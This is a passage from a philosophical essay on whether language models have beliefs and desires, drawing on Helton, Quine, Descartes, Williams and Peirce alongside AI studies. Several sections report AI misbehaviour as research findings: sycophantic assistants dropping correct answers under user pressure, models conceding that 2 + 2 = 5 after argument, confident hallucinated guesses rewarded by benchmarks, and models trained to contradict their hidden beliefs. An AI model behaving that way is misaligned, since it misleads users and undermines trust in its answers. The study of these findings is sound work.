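|---|---|
| High-ranked instead of low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome instead of no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is no better than chance. A direct appeal for effort improved the models' work, so they could evidently do better. But the prospect of an outcome they supposedly preferred made no reliable difference.

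One possible explanation is that the models didn't believe the promise. Someone who badly wants a policy to pass won't work harder for a sponsor she thinks is imaginary, and Ramsey's theory implies that her behaviour alone won't show whether she lacks the belief or the desire. Models wrote worse when success would supposedly lead to harm, which counts somewhat against this explanation. However, the researchers chose those harmful outcomes because post-training had probably taught models to avoid them, so the effect could be a trained reaction to harmful text, whether or not a model believed the promise.

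Other experiments suggest that many of these preferences depend on the situation rather than on the model. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compares more than 1.2 million choices by five models in five contexts of use, and finds that the context changes their preferences far more than rewording the question or reordering the options does. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a single model has several preference rankings. In *What Do LLMs Want?* (2026), Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues had models divide money in economic games. Most models favoured equal shares, but hiding the social setting or altering the models' activations could make them behave more selfishly.

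People's wants also vary with the situation. A woman may be generous at home and ruthless at work, and we would still explain her actions in each place by what she wants there. On an interpretationist view, a model could have desires in one conversation that it doesn't have in the next. These would be enough for Stalnaker's account if they combined with the model's beliefs to produce action. An agent repairing software may be a better example than a model choosing between lives in two countries. If the agent comes to believe that the fault is in a different file, it opens that file because it is trying to make the test pass, regardless of who gave it that goal.

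## Whether belief requires the ability to change one's mind

A coding agent that opens a different file after a test fails seems to have changed its mind about where the fault is. Many philosophers think beliefs have to respond to evidence in some way like this, and that this separates believing something from supposing or pretending it. But people often keep their opinions despite strong evidence against them, so if beliefs always had to respond to evidence, people would have few beliefs.

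*If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It* (Helton, 2020) defends a weaker requirement, the revisability view. It holds that a believer must be able to revise a belief when she has strong evidence against it, though she may be reluctant to and may never do it. The view concerns only how people revise beliefs, so it allows that they may have formed those beliefs for terrible reasons.

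### Helton's argument

Helton's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If someone believes a claim and has strong enough evidence that it is false, rationality requires her to revise the belief.
2. If rationality requires someone to revise a mental state, she can revise it with the psychological mechanisms and skills she already has.
3. So if someone believes a claim and has strong enough evidence that it is false, she can revise the belief with the mechanisms and skills she already has.

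A believer can revise a belief by holding it less strongly, suspending judgement or giving it up. The evidence must also be undefeated, which means that nothing else she knows cancels it.

The first premise fits ordinary judgements. A mother who believes that her daughter has never stolen anything, and then sees footage of her daughter shoplifting, ought to reconsider. Loyalty might give the mother a moral reason to trust her daughter, but even if that reason were stronger, she would still be rationally required to reconsider. Some critics object that people can't be obliged to do what they can't do at will. Helton replies that people ought to feel remorse when they hurt a friend, although nobody can feel remorse at will.

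The second premise is a version of the principle that "ought" implies "can". A document in Mandarin may oblige someone who reads Mandarin to change her mind, but not someone who can't read it. One could say that the second person lacks the evidence, so Helton adds the case of someone in the middle of a long proof who has all the information she needs but is already thinking as hard as she can. She isn't irrational if she fails to reach the conclusion.

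Only a person's mechanisms and skills limit what rationality can require of them, not their other mental states. A juror who dislikes a defendant may be unable to believe in his innocence while the dislike lasts. But the juror still counts as able to believe it, and ought to, because he would follow the evidence if he didn't dislike the defendant. By contrast, someone who could learn Mandarin next year isn't able to read it now, because she doesn't yet have the skill.

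The second premise is open to doubt. Rationality might set standards that some minds can't meet, just as a man who has gambled away a loan still owes the money. In *Delusions and Madmen*, Smithies, Lennon and Samuels accept that anyone who has beliefs ought to hold them rationally, but they argue against the further claim that having beliefs requires meeting this standard to some extent.

Helton's conclusion also has a strange consequence, which she accepts. Sheryl learns from good evidence that her local farmers' market is on Fridays. A small brain lesion then leaves her unable to give up this one view, though the rest of her mind works normally. The market moves to Sundays, her friends keep telling her so, and she comes across it herself one Sunday, but she still turns up every Friday. According to Helton, Sheryl doesn't believe that the market is on Fridays, but is only supposing it, pretending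 it or entertaining the thought.

Most people would say that Sheryl believes it, since she sincerely says so, acts on it and draws conclusions from it. Helton answers that someone can do all three without believing. Carolyn, a teenager in the novel *Uncle Vampire*, talks, acts and reasons as though her uncle were a vampire. He is actually abusing her, and Helton thinks the vampire story is an elaborate pretence that helps her cope with what she really believes about him.

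Carolyn's case may well show that the three signs are not enough for belief. But she has another belief that conflicts with the pretence and explains it, while Sheryl has no other opinion about market day. The argument also implies that if the market had stayed on Fridays, the lesion would have ended Sheryl's belief without changing anything she said or did, which is hard to accept. The argument is more persuasive for a mind that could never revise any of its opinions. Such a mind would not be keeping track of the world, so it would be doubtful that it had beliefs.

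### Delusions and religious convictions

Clinical delusions look rather like Sheryl's fixed idea. People with Cotard's delusion think they are dead, and people with Capgras delusion think an impostor has replaced someone close to them. *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness* (Flores, 2021) describes a patient who thought his own hand belonged to his doctor. When someone asked whether he had ever seen a man with three hands, he replied that the doctor had three arms and so must have three hands.

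Philosophers have drawn opposite conclusions from such cases. Some argue that beliefs respond to evidence and delusions don't, so delusions are not beliefs. Others, including Lisa Bortolotti, argue that delusions are beliefs, so beliefs don't have to respond to evidence. Saying that people believe their delusions helps to explain their behavior. In one review of 260 people with Capgras delusion, for example, 18% had attacked the supposed impostor.

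Flores thinks both sides are wrong to assume that delusions can't respond to evidence. Flores argues that people with delusions have the ability to respond to evidence, but that strange experiences, motives and biases get in its way, just as someone able to run ten kilometres in under 40 minutes may fail to do so when she is injured or tired. Philosophers say that such factors mask an ability. *The Revisability View of Belief*, an earlier draft of Helton's argument, gives the example of a glass wrapped in thick padding, which is still fragile even though it won't break if dropped.

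If Flores is right, delusions can be beliefs on Helton's view. But one could blame almost any failure to respond to evidence on a mask, so her claim needs support from cases in which the person responds once the suspected mask is removed. The claim may also be true of only some delusions. Flores admits she can't rule out that delusions after local brain damage work quite differently from those in schizophrenia.

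Van Leeuwen (2014), in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, argues that many religious convictions are a separate kind of attitude, which he calls "credence" (the term doesn't mean a degree of belief here). On his account, factual beliefs guide people in every practical setting, shape their other attitudes and change in response to evidence. People feel free to elaborate on their religious credences, and revise them in response to special authorities rather than evidence. A shopkeeper who believes that his shop has a back door will rely on this at any hour. If he also says that God sees everything, but acts on it only in church, Van Leeuwen would suspect that he holds the two views in different ways.

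Levy, in *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs*, replies that people are just as inconsistent about many non-religious matters, and that supernatural beliefs often guide behaviour outside religious settings. Van Leeuwen, in *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation*, rejects Levy's explanation that both kinds of attitude shift with how intuitive an idea seems at the time. But a review of Van Leeuwen's later book, *Religion as Make-Believe*, points out that he has no systematic evidence of how many religious people are make-believers rather than true believers.

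Helton's test is whether a person could revise a conviction, and some people do lose their faith because of evidence or argument. A conviction that someone acts on only in church might therefore pass her test and fail Van Leeuwen's. Language models may often be in the same position, because what they say depends so much on the setting.

### Fixed weights and changing answers

A sceptic can use Helton's argument against language models. Once training is over, a model's weights stay the same however many users show it that it is wrong. If its supposed standing beliefs are in its weights, it can't revise them, so in Helton's view they aren't beliefs.

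Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can learn from its context. If a user asks for Marie Curie's nationality after giving Einstein's and Gandhi's as examples, the model often answers better than it would without the examples. They also cite Sang Michael Xie and colleagues, who found that GPT-2 learned from examples much as an ideal Bayesian reasoner would.

The Curie example is rather weak, since the other two names may only indicate what kind of answer the user wants. A better example is a model that suggests a diagnosis and drops it when a blood test rules it out. Chen and colleagues found that models don't follow Bayes' theorem consistently, but Helton requires only the ability to revise, which this model seems to have.

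Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models might have occurrent beliefs without standing ones. A model's activations change as evidence comes in, so the states they contain can be beliefs. The fixed representations in its weights would guide its answers and reasoning without being beliefs. Such a model would have no beliefs while nobody was using it. Its mind would be very unlike a person's, because nearly all of a person's beliefs are standing ones.

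Helton intends her argument to cover both standing and occurrent beliefs, but it may not rule out standing beliefs in models. Brain surgery in 1953 left Henry Molaison unable to form most kinds of lasting memory. Suppose someone had proved to him that something he learned at school was false. He could have followed the proof and agreed, then forgotten it within minutes and returned to his old opinion. It would be wrong to conclude that he had no standing beliefs about what he learned at school. If revising them for a few minutes was enough in his case, it is hard to see why revising for the length of a conversation isn't enough for a model. A critic could reply that Molaison had once been able to revise those beliefs permanently, but a model's weights also changed constantly during training.

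Goldstein and Levinstein describe agents that begin every session with no memory of earlier ones, but many systems can now save notes and read them later, which lets their revisions last. Suppose an assistant reads an official announcement that a country has moved its capital. It saves a note, gives the new answer for months, and deletes the note when the government cancels the move. The model and its notes together have a lasting state that responds to evidence.

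Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a similar case about people in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes a museum's address in a notebook and looks it up when he wants to go. They argued that the notebook plays the same part in his life as memory does in other people's, so he believes the museum is at that address even before he looks. Someone who accepts this has little reason to deny that an assistant's notes can hold beliefs, provided the software retrieves them reliably enough that the assistant doesn't go back to naming the old capital.

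Further training changes the weights, but it may not count as the kind of ability Helton has in mind. A person who could read Mandarin after a year of lessons can't read it today, and a model that would give a better answer after retraining may be equally unable to revise its answer now. Developers can also train false claims into a model, so a change of weights need not be a response to evidence. A system that adjusted its own weights in response to what it discovered would be a better candidate. In her draft, Helton says we should judge a machine's states by the mechanisms typical of that machine, and for such a system, adjusting its weights would be one of them.

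### Revising a belief and giving in

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.8 that a museum is open on Mondays, so its odds are 4 to 1. It then finds a notice that is nine times likelier to exist if the museum is closed on Mondays than if it is open. By Bayes' theorem,

new odds = 4/1 × 1/9 = 4/9

new credence = 4/(4 + 9) ≈ 0.31

The model should now think that the museum is probably closed, without being sure of it.

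A user who only says "No, you're wrong" also provides evidence, but its strength depends on the user. If she is twice as likely to object when the model is wrong as when it is right, the odds fall from 4 to 1 to 4 to 2, and the credence falls to about 0.67. If she would then keep repeating herself whether or not she was right, her later objections add nothing, and the credence should stay at 0.67. If she objected five times and the model treated all five objections as independent, the odds would fall to 4 to 32, and the credence to about 0.11.

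Evidence can cause someone to lose a belief without revising it rationally. Helton imagines someone who believes that there are no extra-terrestrials and then reads in a reliable newspaper that the government has caught one. He falls off his chair in shock, and the blow to his head happens to destroy his old belief. His new state of mind fits the evidence, but only by luck. A model that drops a false claim because the user sounds annoyed has also ended up in a better position by luck.

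Early chatbots often gave in like this. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested five AI assistants and found that they tended to agree with users' opinions and often abandoned correct answers when asked whether they were sure. Researchers call this sycophancy. It probably arose partly because the people who rated replies during post-training sometimes preferred agreeable answers to correct ones.

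Models can also make the opposite mistake. Bryan Wilie and colleagues (2024) gave them problems in which new information sometimes required a different conclusion. Even large models did little better than chance. They changed some answers too readily and kept others that they should have changed.

Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues (2025) found both tendencies in the same models, which included Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. Each model answered a question, received advice that supposedly came from another model, and then answered again. In some trials the model could see its first answer. In others the researchers hid it, which wouldn't work with people because they would remember what they had just said. A model that could see its first answer was more confident in it and less likely to change it. Yet the models also gave too much weight to advice that disagreed with their first answer, compared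 with advice that agreed.

Sycophancy doesn't show that a model is unable to revise its beliefs rationally. The habit of pleasing users could be masking that ability, much as dislike masks the juror's. To test this, researchers could make the same objection with and without good evidence, both when the model is right and when it is wrong. If the model has the ability, good evidence should affect its answers in a way that the user's tone alone does not.

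### Hinges and the web of belief

Some beliefs ought to be so hard to change that even an ideal reasoner would look stubborn about them. If someone has a credence of 0.999999 that two and two make four, evidence that is nine times as likely if this is false as if it is true should lower that credence only to about 0.99999.

Ludwig Wittgenstein gave a different reason for such stubbornness in *On Certainty*, a set of notes published after his death. He thought that people can doubt some things only if they don't doubt others. A chemist who wonders what is in a test tube doesn't also wonder whether the test tube exists. Wittgenstein compared these certainties to the hinges on which a door turns. "I have hands" is a standard example. People don't normally believe it because of evidence, since any evidence they could offer would be less certain than the claim.

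Duncan Pritchard concludes that our commitments to such hinges aren't beliefs in the sense that matters for knowledge, because they don't respond to evidence. Helton's view implies something similar about any hinge that a person couldn't give up even with strong evidence against it, except for claims against which there could be no evidence. But people can give up some hinges. One of Wittgenstein's examples of a certainty was that nobody had ever been to the moon, and his book came out in 1969, the year of the first landing.

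W. V. Quine argued that people are more reluctant to give up a belief when more of their other beliefs depend on it. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) and later work, he described a person's beliefs as something like a web that touches experience only at its edges. Someone who puts two apples in an empty bag, adds two more and then counts five will assume that she miscounted. If she gave up arithmetic instead, she would have to rethink her bank balance, her age and almost everything else involving numbers. Arithmetic is near the centre of the web, where a change would affect the most other beliefs. Quine thought people could in principle revise even the centre, but had good reason to leave it until last.

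On this view, giving up arithmetic because a friend insisted would be as serious a failure as being unable to change one's mind about market day. Resistance to weak objections is therefore a sign that a system's beliefs are connected to one another, as long as strong enough evidence could still change them.

### A test of core beliefs

*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) examines whether language models protect the centre of the web of belief. It discusses earlier research by Kim and Thorne (2024), in which models sometimes protected basic facts when they met a contradiction, but often treated all claims as equally open to revision.

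Sokol and colleagues challenged models with five false statements: that the Earth is flat, that the Apollo moon landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false, and that 2 + 2 = 5. They tested eight models available by October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and then eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model had five separate conversations about each statement. A conversation ended when the model gave way or after 20 challenges.

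The four broad kinds of challenge were appeals to friendship and trust, doubts about whether a model can know anything, arguments based on the model's earlier concessions, and criticisms of its way of arguing. None included evidence about the statement itself, such as a measurement of the Earth.

In the revised version of the paper, from October 2026, a model gives way if it endorses the false statement or explicitly suspends judgement about the true one. It doesn't give way if it admits that it can't be certain but still affirms the true statement. The researchers counted a failure if a model gave way in any of the five conversations.

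All eight older models gave up their position under social pressure alone, typically after three to eight turns. Social pressure had no effect on four of the newer models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5). They replied that trust doesn't override facts, and they held their position when the user expressed frustration or threatened to leave. But they also gave it up after longer and more philosophical challenges.

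The rule about any one conversation makes failure easy to record. If a model had a 10% chance of giving way in each conversation, and the conversations were independent, its chance of failing on a given statement would be

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

Over all 25 conversations, it would have about a 93% chance of giving way at least once. In the first version of the paper, Sokol and colleagues defended the rule by saying that a user has one conversation, not an average of several. But a user who will have only one conversation has even more reason to want to know how often models give way. The revised version says that the results don't show how often they do.

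The study had no human participants either, so it can't show that people would do better. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors had confidently given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the actors in about a third of such trials, but about three-quarters did so at least once. If going along once counted as failure, most of them would have failed, even though they could plainly see the right answer. Many said afterwards that they hadn't believed the answer they gave. Similarly, a student who has just read Descartes might concede in a seminar that she can't know the Earth is round, but still act as though it is when she plans a trip.

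Sokol and colleagues have narrowed their conclusion since May 2026. They originally wrote that all current models lack a key component of human-level cognition, and that the order of the challenges didn't matter. They now claim only that the models they tested could be made to back down under the conditions they used, and they leave open whether the order matters. They also acknowledge that testing one statement per subject can't show whether models are firmer about mathematics than about geography.

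The narrower conclusion is well supported, but a model that gives in may not have changed its mind. After GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat, it described a sun that circles overhead like a lamp. The first version of the paper treated this as a sign that the new view had spread to the model's other claims, as beliefs do. The revised version notes that the model could also have been working out what would follow if the Earth were flat. One test would be to ask it, later in the same conversation, to plan a flight from Sydney to Santiago. If it still used a globe, it would have changed what it said about the Earth's shape without changing the opinion it acts on.

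The five statements also differ in how central they are. If Spain moved its capital, people would have to change hardly any of their other beliefs about the world. A model that is easily persuaded that Barcelona is the capital is gullible, but it isn't giving up anything near the centre of Quine's web. Arithmetic is a much better test because it lies closer to the centre.

The newer models' greater resistance is encouraging, but its cause is uncertain. It could come from a better grasp of which claims other claims depend on, or from training against well-known conspiracy theories, and the conversations alone aren't enough to tell which. Strikingly, philosophical arguments persuaded the models where social pressure failed. Doubts about whether a model can know anything apply equally to every claim, so they give it no reason to prefer 5 to 4 as the sum of 2 and 2. The models may have been too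 responsive to argument, because they didn't treat the sum as more certain than the clever reasoning against it. When a proof seems to show that 1 equals 2, people usually look for the mistake in the proof.

### Drift in conversation

A model's stated views can change even when nobody is trying to change them. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models two questionnaires based on research into how people see the world. One has 18 items about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, and the other has 42 questions on subjects such as human nature, knowledge and the source of morality. When a model answered the first questionnaire repeatedly without a special prompt, its scores hardly varied.

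Six of the models then answered after a 60-message conversation between two copies of the same model. These conversations consistently shifted their answers. Several of the models also drifted into what Anthropic has called the "spiritual bliss" attractor, in which the copies thank each other profusely and talk in increasingly abstract spiritual terms. Models gave safer responses on safety tests after talking to their copies, and the conversations that ended in spiritual bliss led to the best-aligned responses overall.

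These shifts don't look like good revision. The copies had only each other to learn from, so they discovered nothing new about whether the world is safe. Two copies of a model might rationally change their minds by thinking something through, as people can, but when different models keep ending up in the same state of gratitude, it looks more like a mood than a conclusion. Moods probably affect people's answers to such questions too, and few people would abandon their overall view of the world because they rated it slightly less enticing than they did the day before.

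Lopez-Sola and colleagues use "belief" in a functional sense, for whatever helps to explain and predict a model's behaviour, and leave open whether models believe things as people do. For Helton, it would matter how a model responded to evidence after drifting. If its own output had led it to treat the world as very safe, it ought to become less sure of this after reading reliable reports of rising violence. It would look more like Sheryl on her way to the market if it acknowledged the reports but carried on as before.

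## Whether belief requires the freedom to doubt

Helton requires only that a believer be able to revise a belief in response to strong evidence. A sceptic might worry that a machine could do this mechanically, as a thermostat responds to a warming room, without making up its mind. The sceptic might therefore say that a believer must also be free to doubt.

Philosophers who connect belief with freedom mean different kinds of freedom. René Descartes thought that people control whether they assent to an idea. Donald Davidson, Christine Korsgaard and Richard Moran have written about the ability to step back from a belief and ask whether it is true. Jean-Paul Sartre and Simone de Beauvoir saw people as free agents who take a stand and are responsible for it. A system could have one of these freedoms without the others. For example, a spam filter that leaves doubtful messages for its user to sort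 in a sense withholds a verdict, but it can't ask whether its earlier verdicts were true.

### Descartes and Spinoza on assent

In the Fourth Meditation of his *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), Descartes asks why people make mistakes if a good God created them. He answers that judging takes two faculties, the intellect and the will. The intellect only presents ideas, which are not errors in themselves. The will affirms an idea, denies it or does neither. Because the intellect is limited and the will is not, people can affirm things they don't properly understand. They can avoid error by withholding assent from anything they don't perceive clearly and distinctly.

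Descartes thought that people sometimes can't withhold assent. When he saw clearly that he existed, he couldn't help judging that he did. He thought this made him more free, since the judgment came from his own understanding and nothing outside forced it. So on his view, someone can believe that two and three make five even if they're unable to doubt it. But a machine would fail his requirement if it had to affirm every idea it had.

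In his *Ethics* (1677), Baruch Spinoza denied that assenting to an idea is a separate act from understanding it. He thought that a child who imagined a winged horse, and had no other idea that ruled it out, would believe the horse was there. Adults don't, because they have ideas that rule it out. If Spinoza is right, understanding a claim involves accepting it, and doubt comes afterwards as a correction. A being that couldn't withhold assent would then still have beliefs, but too many of them.

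Daniel Gilbert and two colleagues tested this idea in 1990. Their participants read statements about the supposed meanings of Hopi words, such as "A monishna is a star", then saw on a screen whether each was true or false. Sometimes a tone interrupted their thinking, and they had to press a button. After interruptions, participants later remembered 33% of the false statements as true, up from 21%, but they didn't remember more true statements as false. If people first understood a statement and then either accepted or rejected it, the interruptions should have disrupted both equally. In a 1993 experiment, participants read crime reports with the false details printed in red. Those who had to watch for a certain digit while they read recommended prison sentences of about 11 years when the false details made the crime sound worse, and about 6 years when the details made it sound milder. Without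 the distraction, the difference was about a year.

Later experiments suggest that this happens only under some conditions. Someone who has never heard of a monishna has no reason to doubt that it is a star. When Tobias Richter and colleagues (2009) used statements that people could check against what they knew, such as "Soft soap is edible", interruptions no longer had this effect. Chris Street and Daniel Richardson (2015) found that people were less biased towards believing when they could answer that they were unsure. So people don't seem to accept everything they understand, though they may accept it by default when they know nothing about the subject.

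These results don't support Descartes's account of the will either. People who reject the claim about soap do so almost at once because of what they already know, and this looks no more like a free choice than accepting the claim would.

### Believing at will

In 1988, William Alston proposed testing whether people can believe at will by having them try to believe, right now, that the United States is still a British colony. Most people would fail even if offered $500 million. They could take indirect steps, such as paying a hypnotist, but *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), a handout from a Harvard philosophy course, compares such methods to making oneself blush by getting into an embarrassing situation, which isn't the same as blushing at will.

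Alston thought that people just happen to be unable to believe at will. David Hume had a similar view, according to *Deciding to Believe Without Self-Deception*, which compares the inability to people's lack of control over hiccups. Bernard Williams argued in his essay "Deciding to Believe" that the inability follows from the nature of belief, which aims at truth. If a woman could acquire a belief at will, she would know that she could acquire it whether or not it was true. But she couldn't regard a state as her belief, as something she takes to be true, while knowing that she had produced it regardless of the truth. So she could never recognize that she had used this ability.

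The last step is open to objection. People know that they can forget things, even though nobody can know exactly what she has forgotten while she is still forgetting it. The handout gives this example with the reply that forgetting isn't an action, whereas people normally know what they are doing. Williams's argument also seems weaker against someone who claims to choose her beliefs only when the evidence is evenly balanced.

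Even if Williams is wrong, Alston's more modest claim is enough to show that belief can't require the power to choose what to believe, because if it did, hardly anybody would believe anything. Descartes asks only for the power to withhold assent, but people can't do that at will either. Someone who is reading can't suspend judgement about whether she is reading. People can, however, decide whether to keep investigating. A juror who finds the first witness convincing can still choose to hear the defence before she reaches a verdict, and perhaps Descartes noticed this kind of control.

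### Williams's machine

Williams also imagined a machine that takes in evidence and reports its conclusions. Its states can be true or false and can result from the evidence. But it has no will, so unlike a person, it can't choose to be insincere. According to the handout, Williams thought we would credit this machine with a basic kind of knowledge but not a basic kind of belief. He concluded that something can know a fact without believing it. If so, a language model's knowing that Paris is the capital of France would not be enough to show that it believes this.

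The machine lacks freedom over what it says, not over what it accepts, and it is hard to see why belief should require freedom over what one says. If a brain injury left a woman unable to lie or keep a secret, her friends would have better evidence of her beliefs than before, and no reason to think she had lost them. Williams could reply that she still has a will, which she exercises in everything else she does. But then belief would depend on having a will, and the capacity for insincerity would only be a sign of one.

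Language models are less like Williams's machine than they may seem, because their words can differ from their inner states, as in the models that Cooney trained to contradict their hidden beliefs. It is doubtful whether a model chooses to be insincere when a developer trained it to state a falsehood or a user asked for one. A model that misleads its user without such training or a request would be a better candidate for choosing insincerity.

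### Stepping back from a belief

Davidson's requirement is stricter than Helton's. In "Rational Animals" (1982), he argued that nobody can have a belief without having the concept of belief, which includes the idea that a belief can be false. He gave the example of a man who believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds nothing. In Davidson's view, the man can be surprised only if he realises that his belief was false, so he must be able to think about his own belief. Davidson thought that only creatures with language could do this.

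This implies that dogs don't believe anything. Norman Malcolm had described a dog chasing a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a nearby maple, but the dog doesn't see this. It rears up against the oak and barks into the branches. We would naturally say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

Davidson answered by asking what exactly the dog thinks. The oak might also be the oldest tree in sight, and there seems to be no way to settle whether the dog thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. He added that to have a belief about a tree, a creature needs many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and need water, and that nothing in a dog's behaviour shows that it has them. He allowed that attributing beliefs to the dog may be the best way we have to predict what it will do.

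The question about the oldest tree shows at most that English sentences are too precise to capture what the dog thinks. A two-year-old looking for a ball under the oak can believe that the ball is there without having any idea how old trees are. Surprise also seems possible without thoughts about thoughts. In 1928 Otto Tinklepaugh let monkeys see him put a piece of banana under a cup, then secretly replaced it with lettuce. When the monkeys lifted the cup, they often left the lettuce and searched for the banana. Merely being startled, which is how Davidson could describe their reaction, would give them no reason to search.

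Young children are an even harder case for Davidson. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner (1983) told children about a boy called Maxi, who leaves chocolate in one cupboard. His mother moves it to another while he is out. Most three-year-olds say Maxi will look in the second cupboard, where the chocolate now is. Some psychologists think that even infants understand false beliefs in a way this test doesn't detect. But if three-year-olds lack the idea of a false belief, Davidson's view implies that they have no beliefs, although they plainly have opinions about where the chocolate is.

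Korsgaard and Moran value reflection but don't make it a condition of belief. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard describes how a person can notice that she is inclined to believe something and ask whether she should. Korsgaard thinks other animals can't do this, but she concludes that their perceptions are their beliefs. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Moran argues that a person normally answers the question "Do you believe that it will rain?" by thinking about the weather rather than about herself. He contrasts this with someone who learns from a therapist that she believes her brother betrayed her, but who can't endorse the thought when she considers the facts. Moran treats this as a real belief that she can report only as an observer might. A language model that couldn't reflect might therefore still have beliefs, like an animal's on Korsgaard's view or like this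 woman's on Moran's.

Language models easily produce sentences about whether their earlier answers were true, so a sceptic who relies on Davidson has to explain why those sentences don't express an understanding of the difference between true and false belief. The models may only have learned how people talk about mistakes. That possibility is a reason to test whether what they say about mistakes affects what they do next.

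### Taking a stand

In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Sartre gives the example of believing that his friend Pierre likes him. He can't see Pierre's friendship directly, so he decides to trust in it and acts accordingly. But once he is aware that he only believes it, he is also aware that it might not be so. For Sartre, conscious belief always includes some distance from itself. He thought a mere thing, which is what it is, can't have this distance.

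De Beauvoir was more interested in people who hide from this freedom. In *The Ethics of Ambiguity* (1947), she says that children find the values of adults in the world ready-made, as they find the sky and the trees. Adults can discover that people made these values and that they themselves can question them. What she calls the serious man refuses to do so. He treats a cause as though it had absolute value and forgets that he chose it. One of her examples is a colonial official who makes an idol of a highway and doesn't care how many local people die building it. (De Beauvoir died in 1986, and the dialogues online in which she discusses AI are invented.)

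The fact that a language model never chose what to stand for doesn't show that it can't believe anything. De Beauvoir's serious man is certain that the highway matters, and she blames him for the way he holds this belief. She also describes people whom others have kept in such servitude and ignorance that they can't question the world around them. They are like children in this respect, and both obviously have beliefs. Her account is therefore better as a theory of how to hold values responsibly than as a test for belief. It applies even less to beliefs about plain facts, since believing that Paris is the capital of France hardly involves taking a stand. Whether a model can have values of its own when other people set its goals is a separate question.

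### Freedom as responsiveness to reasons

Pamela Hieronymi, in "Controlling Attitudes" (2006), suggests how believers can be free without believing at will. On her account, to believe something is to have settled for oneself the question of whether it is true. People control their beliefs by thinking about such questions, and their beliefs change as their answers do. By contrast, someone can raise an arm for any reason that seems good enough to her, including a bribe.

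Suppose a patient would recover faster if she believed she would recover. That gives her an excellent reason to want the belief, but it doesn't settle whether she will recover, so she can't form the belief on that basis alone. A good test result could convince her at once. Being unable to believe something just because the belief would help her doesn't make her less free, any more than a judge is less free because she can't convict a defendant she thinks is innocent.

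If this is the freedom that belief requires, it is close to Helton's ability to revise, and animals can have at least a simple form of it. Malcolm's dog would have some if it caught the cat's scent at the maple and moved to that tree. A language model would have some if evidence about a question changed its answer but a reward offered for a different answer did not. The requirement no longer excludes machines just for being machines, but a particular machine may still fail it.

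### Real doubt and doubt on paper

Peirce thought that Descartes had never really doubted most of the things he claimed to doubt. For Peirce a belief is a habit of action, so a real doubt has to interrupt a habit. In "The Fixation of Belief" (1877), he describes doubt as an uneasy state that people struggle to escape, and he calls this struggle inquiry. If a walker doubts that a footbridge will hold her, she stops, tests the first plank and looks for another way across. But a student can write in an essay that the physical world may not exist and then walk home over the same bridge without hesitating. In 1905 Peirce asked whether it counts as doubting to "write down on a piece of paper that you doubt".

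Peirce's description of doubt includes a feeling of unease, and it is unclear whether a language model can feel anything. But the rest of the description concerns what doubt does, which researchers can test in a machine. A real doubt should arise when there is a reason to doubt, change what the system does, lead the system to look for an answer if it can, and end when the system finds one.

### When a model says "I don't know"

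Language models often state plausible falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

They blame this partly on the way developers test models. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with only a 25% chance of being right then expects 0.25 points from a guess and nothing from admitting ignorance. If an error instead costs *L* points, a model with probability *p* of being right can expect

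*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

points from answering. With a penalty of 3, a guess that is 50% likely to be right loses an average of 1 point. It is worth answering only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 0.75 in this case. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

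A confident wrong answer isn't good evidence that a model has no doubts. A student may guess in an exam because the marking scheme rewards guessing, even if she is very unsure of her answer. Likewise, a model that says "I don't know" may only be following a habit that its training rewarded.

Some results suggest that abstaining reflects how likely a model is to be wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave GPT-5-mini 4,326 factual questions. It answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. When told always to guess, it answered nearly everything, but correct answers rose only to 21.8%, while errors rose to 76.7%. It was therefore right on about 9% of the extra questions, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer before.

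Four more powerful models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, generally abstained more often when the prompt set a higher threshold for answering. But with error penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

Smaller models may hardly adjust to a stated confidence threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. The prompt told them to abstain if their probability of being correct was below 75%, and on average they abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised the rate to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the stricter threshold made the models abstain slightly less. When Moon also told the models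 how likely a particular answer was to be correct, they averaged 0.037 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly).

Moon then trained one of the models, OLMo 3, to abstain according to the threshold. With the threshold at 75%, it answered only 1% of questions, but this rose to more than 93% when the prompt also asked it to reply in a few words. A real doubt about an answer shouldn't disappear because someone asks for a short reply, so this looks very much like doubt on paper.

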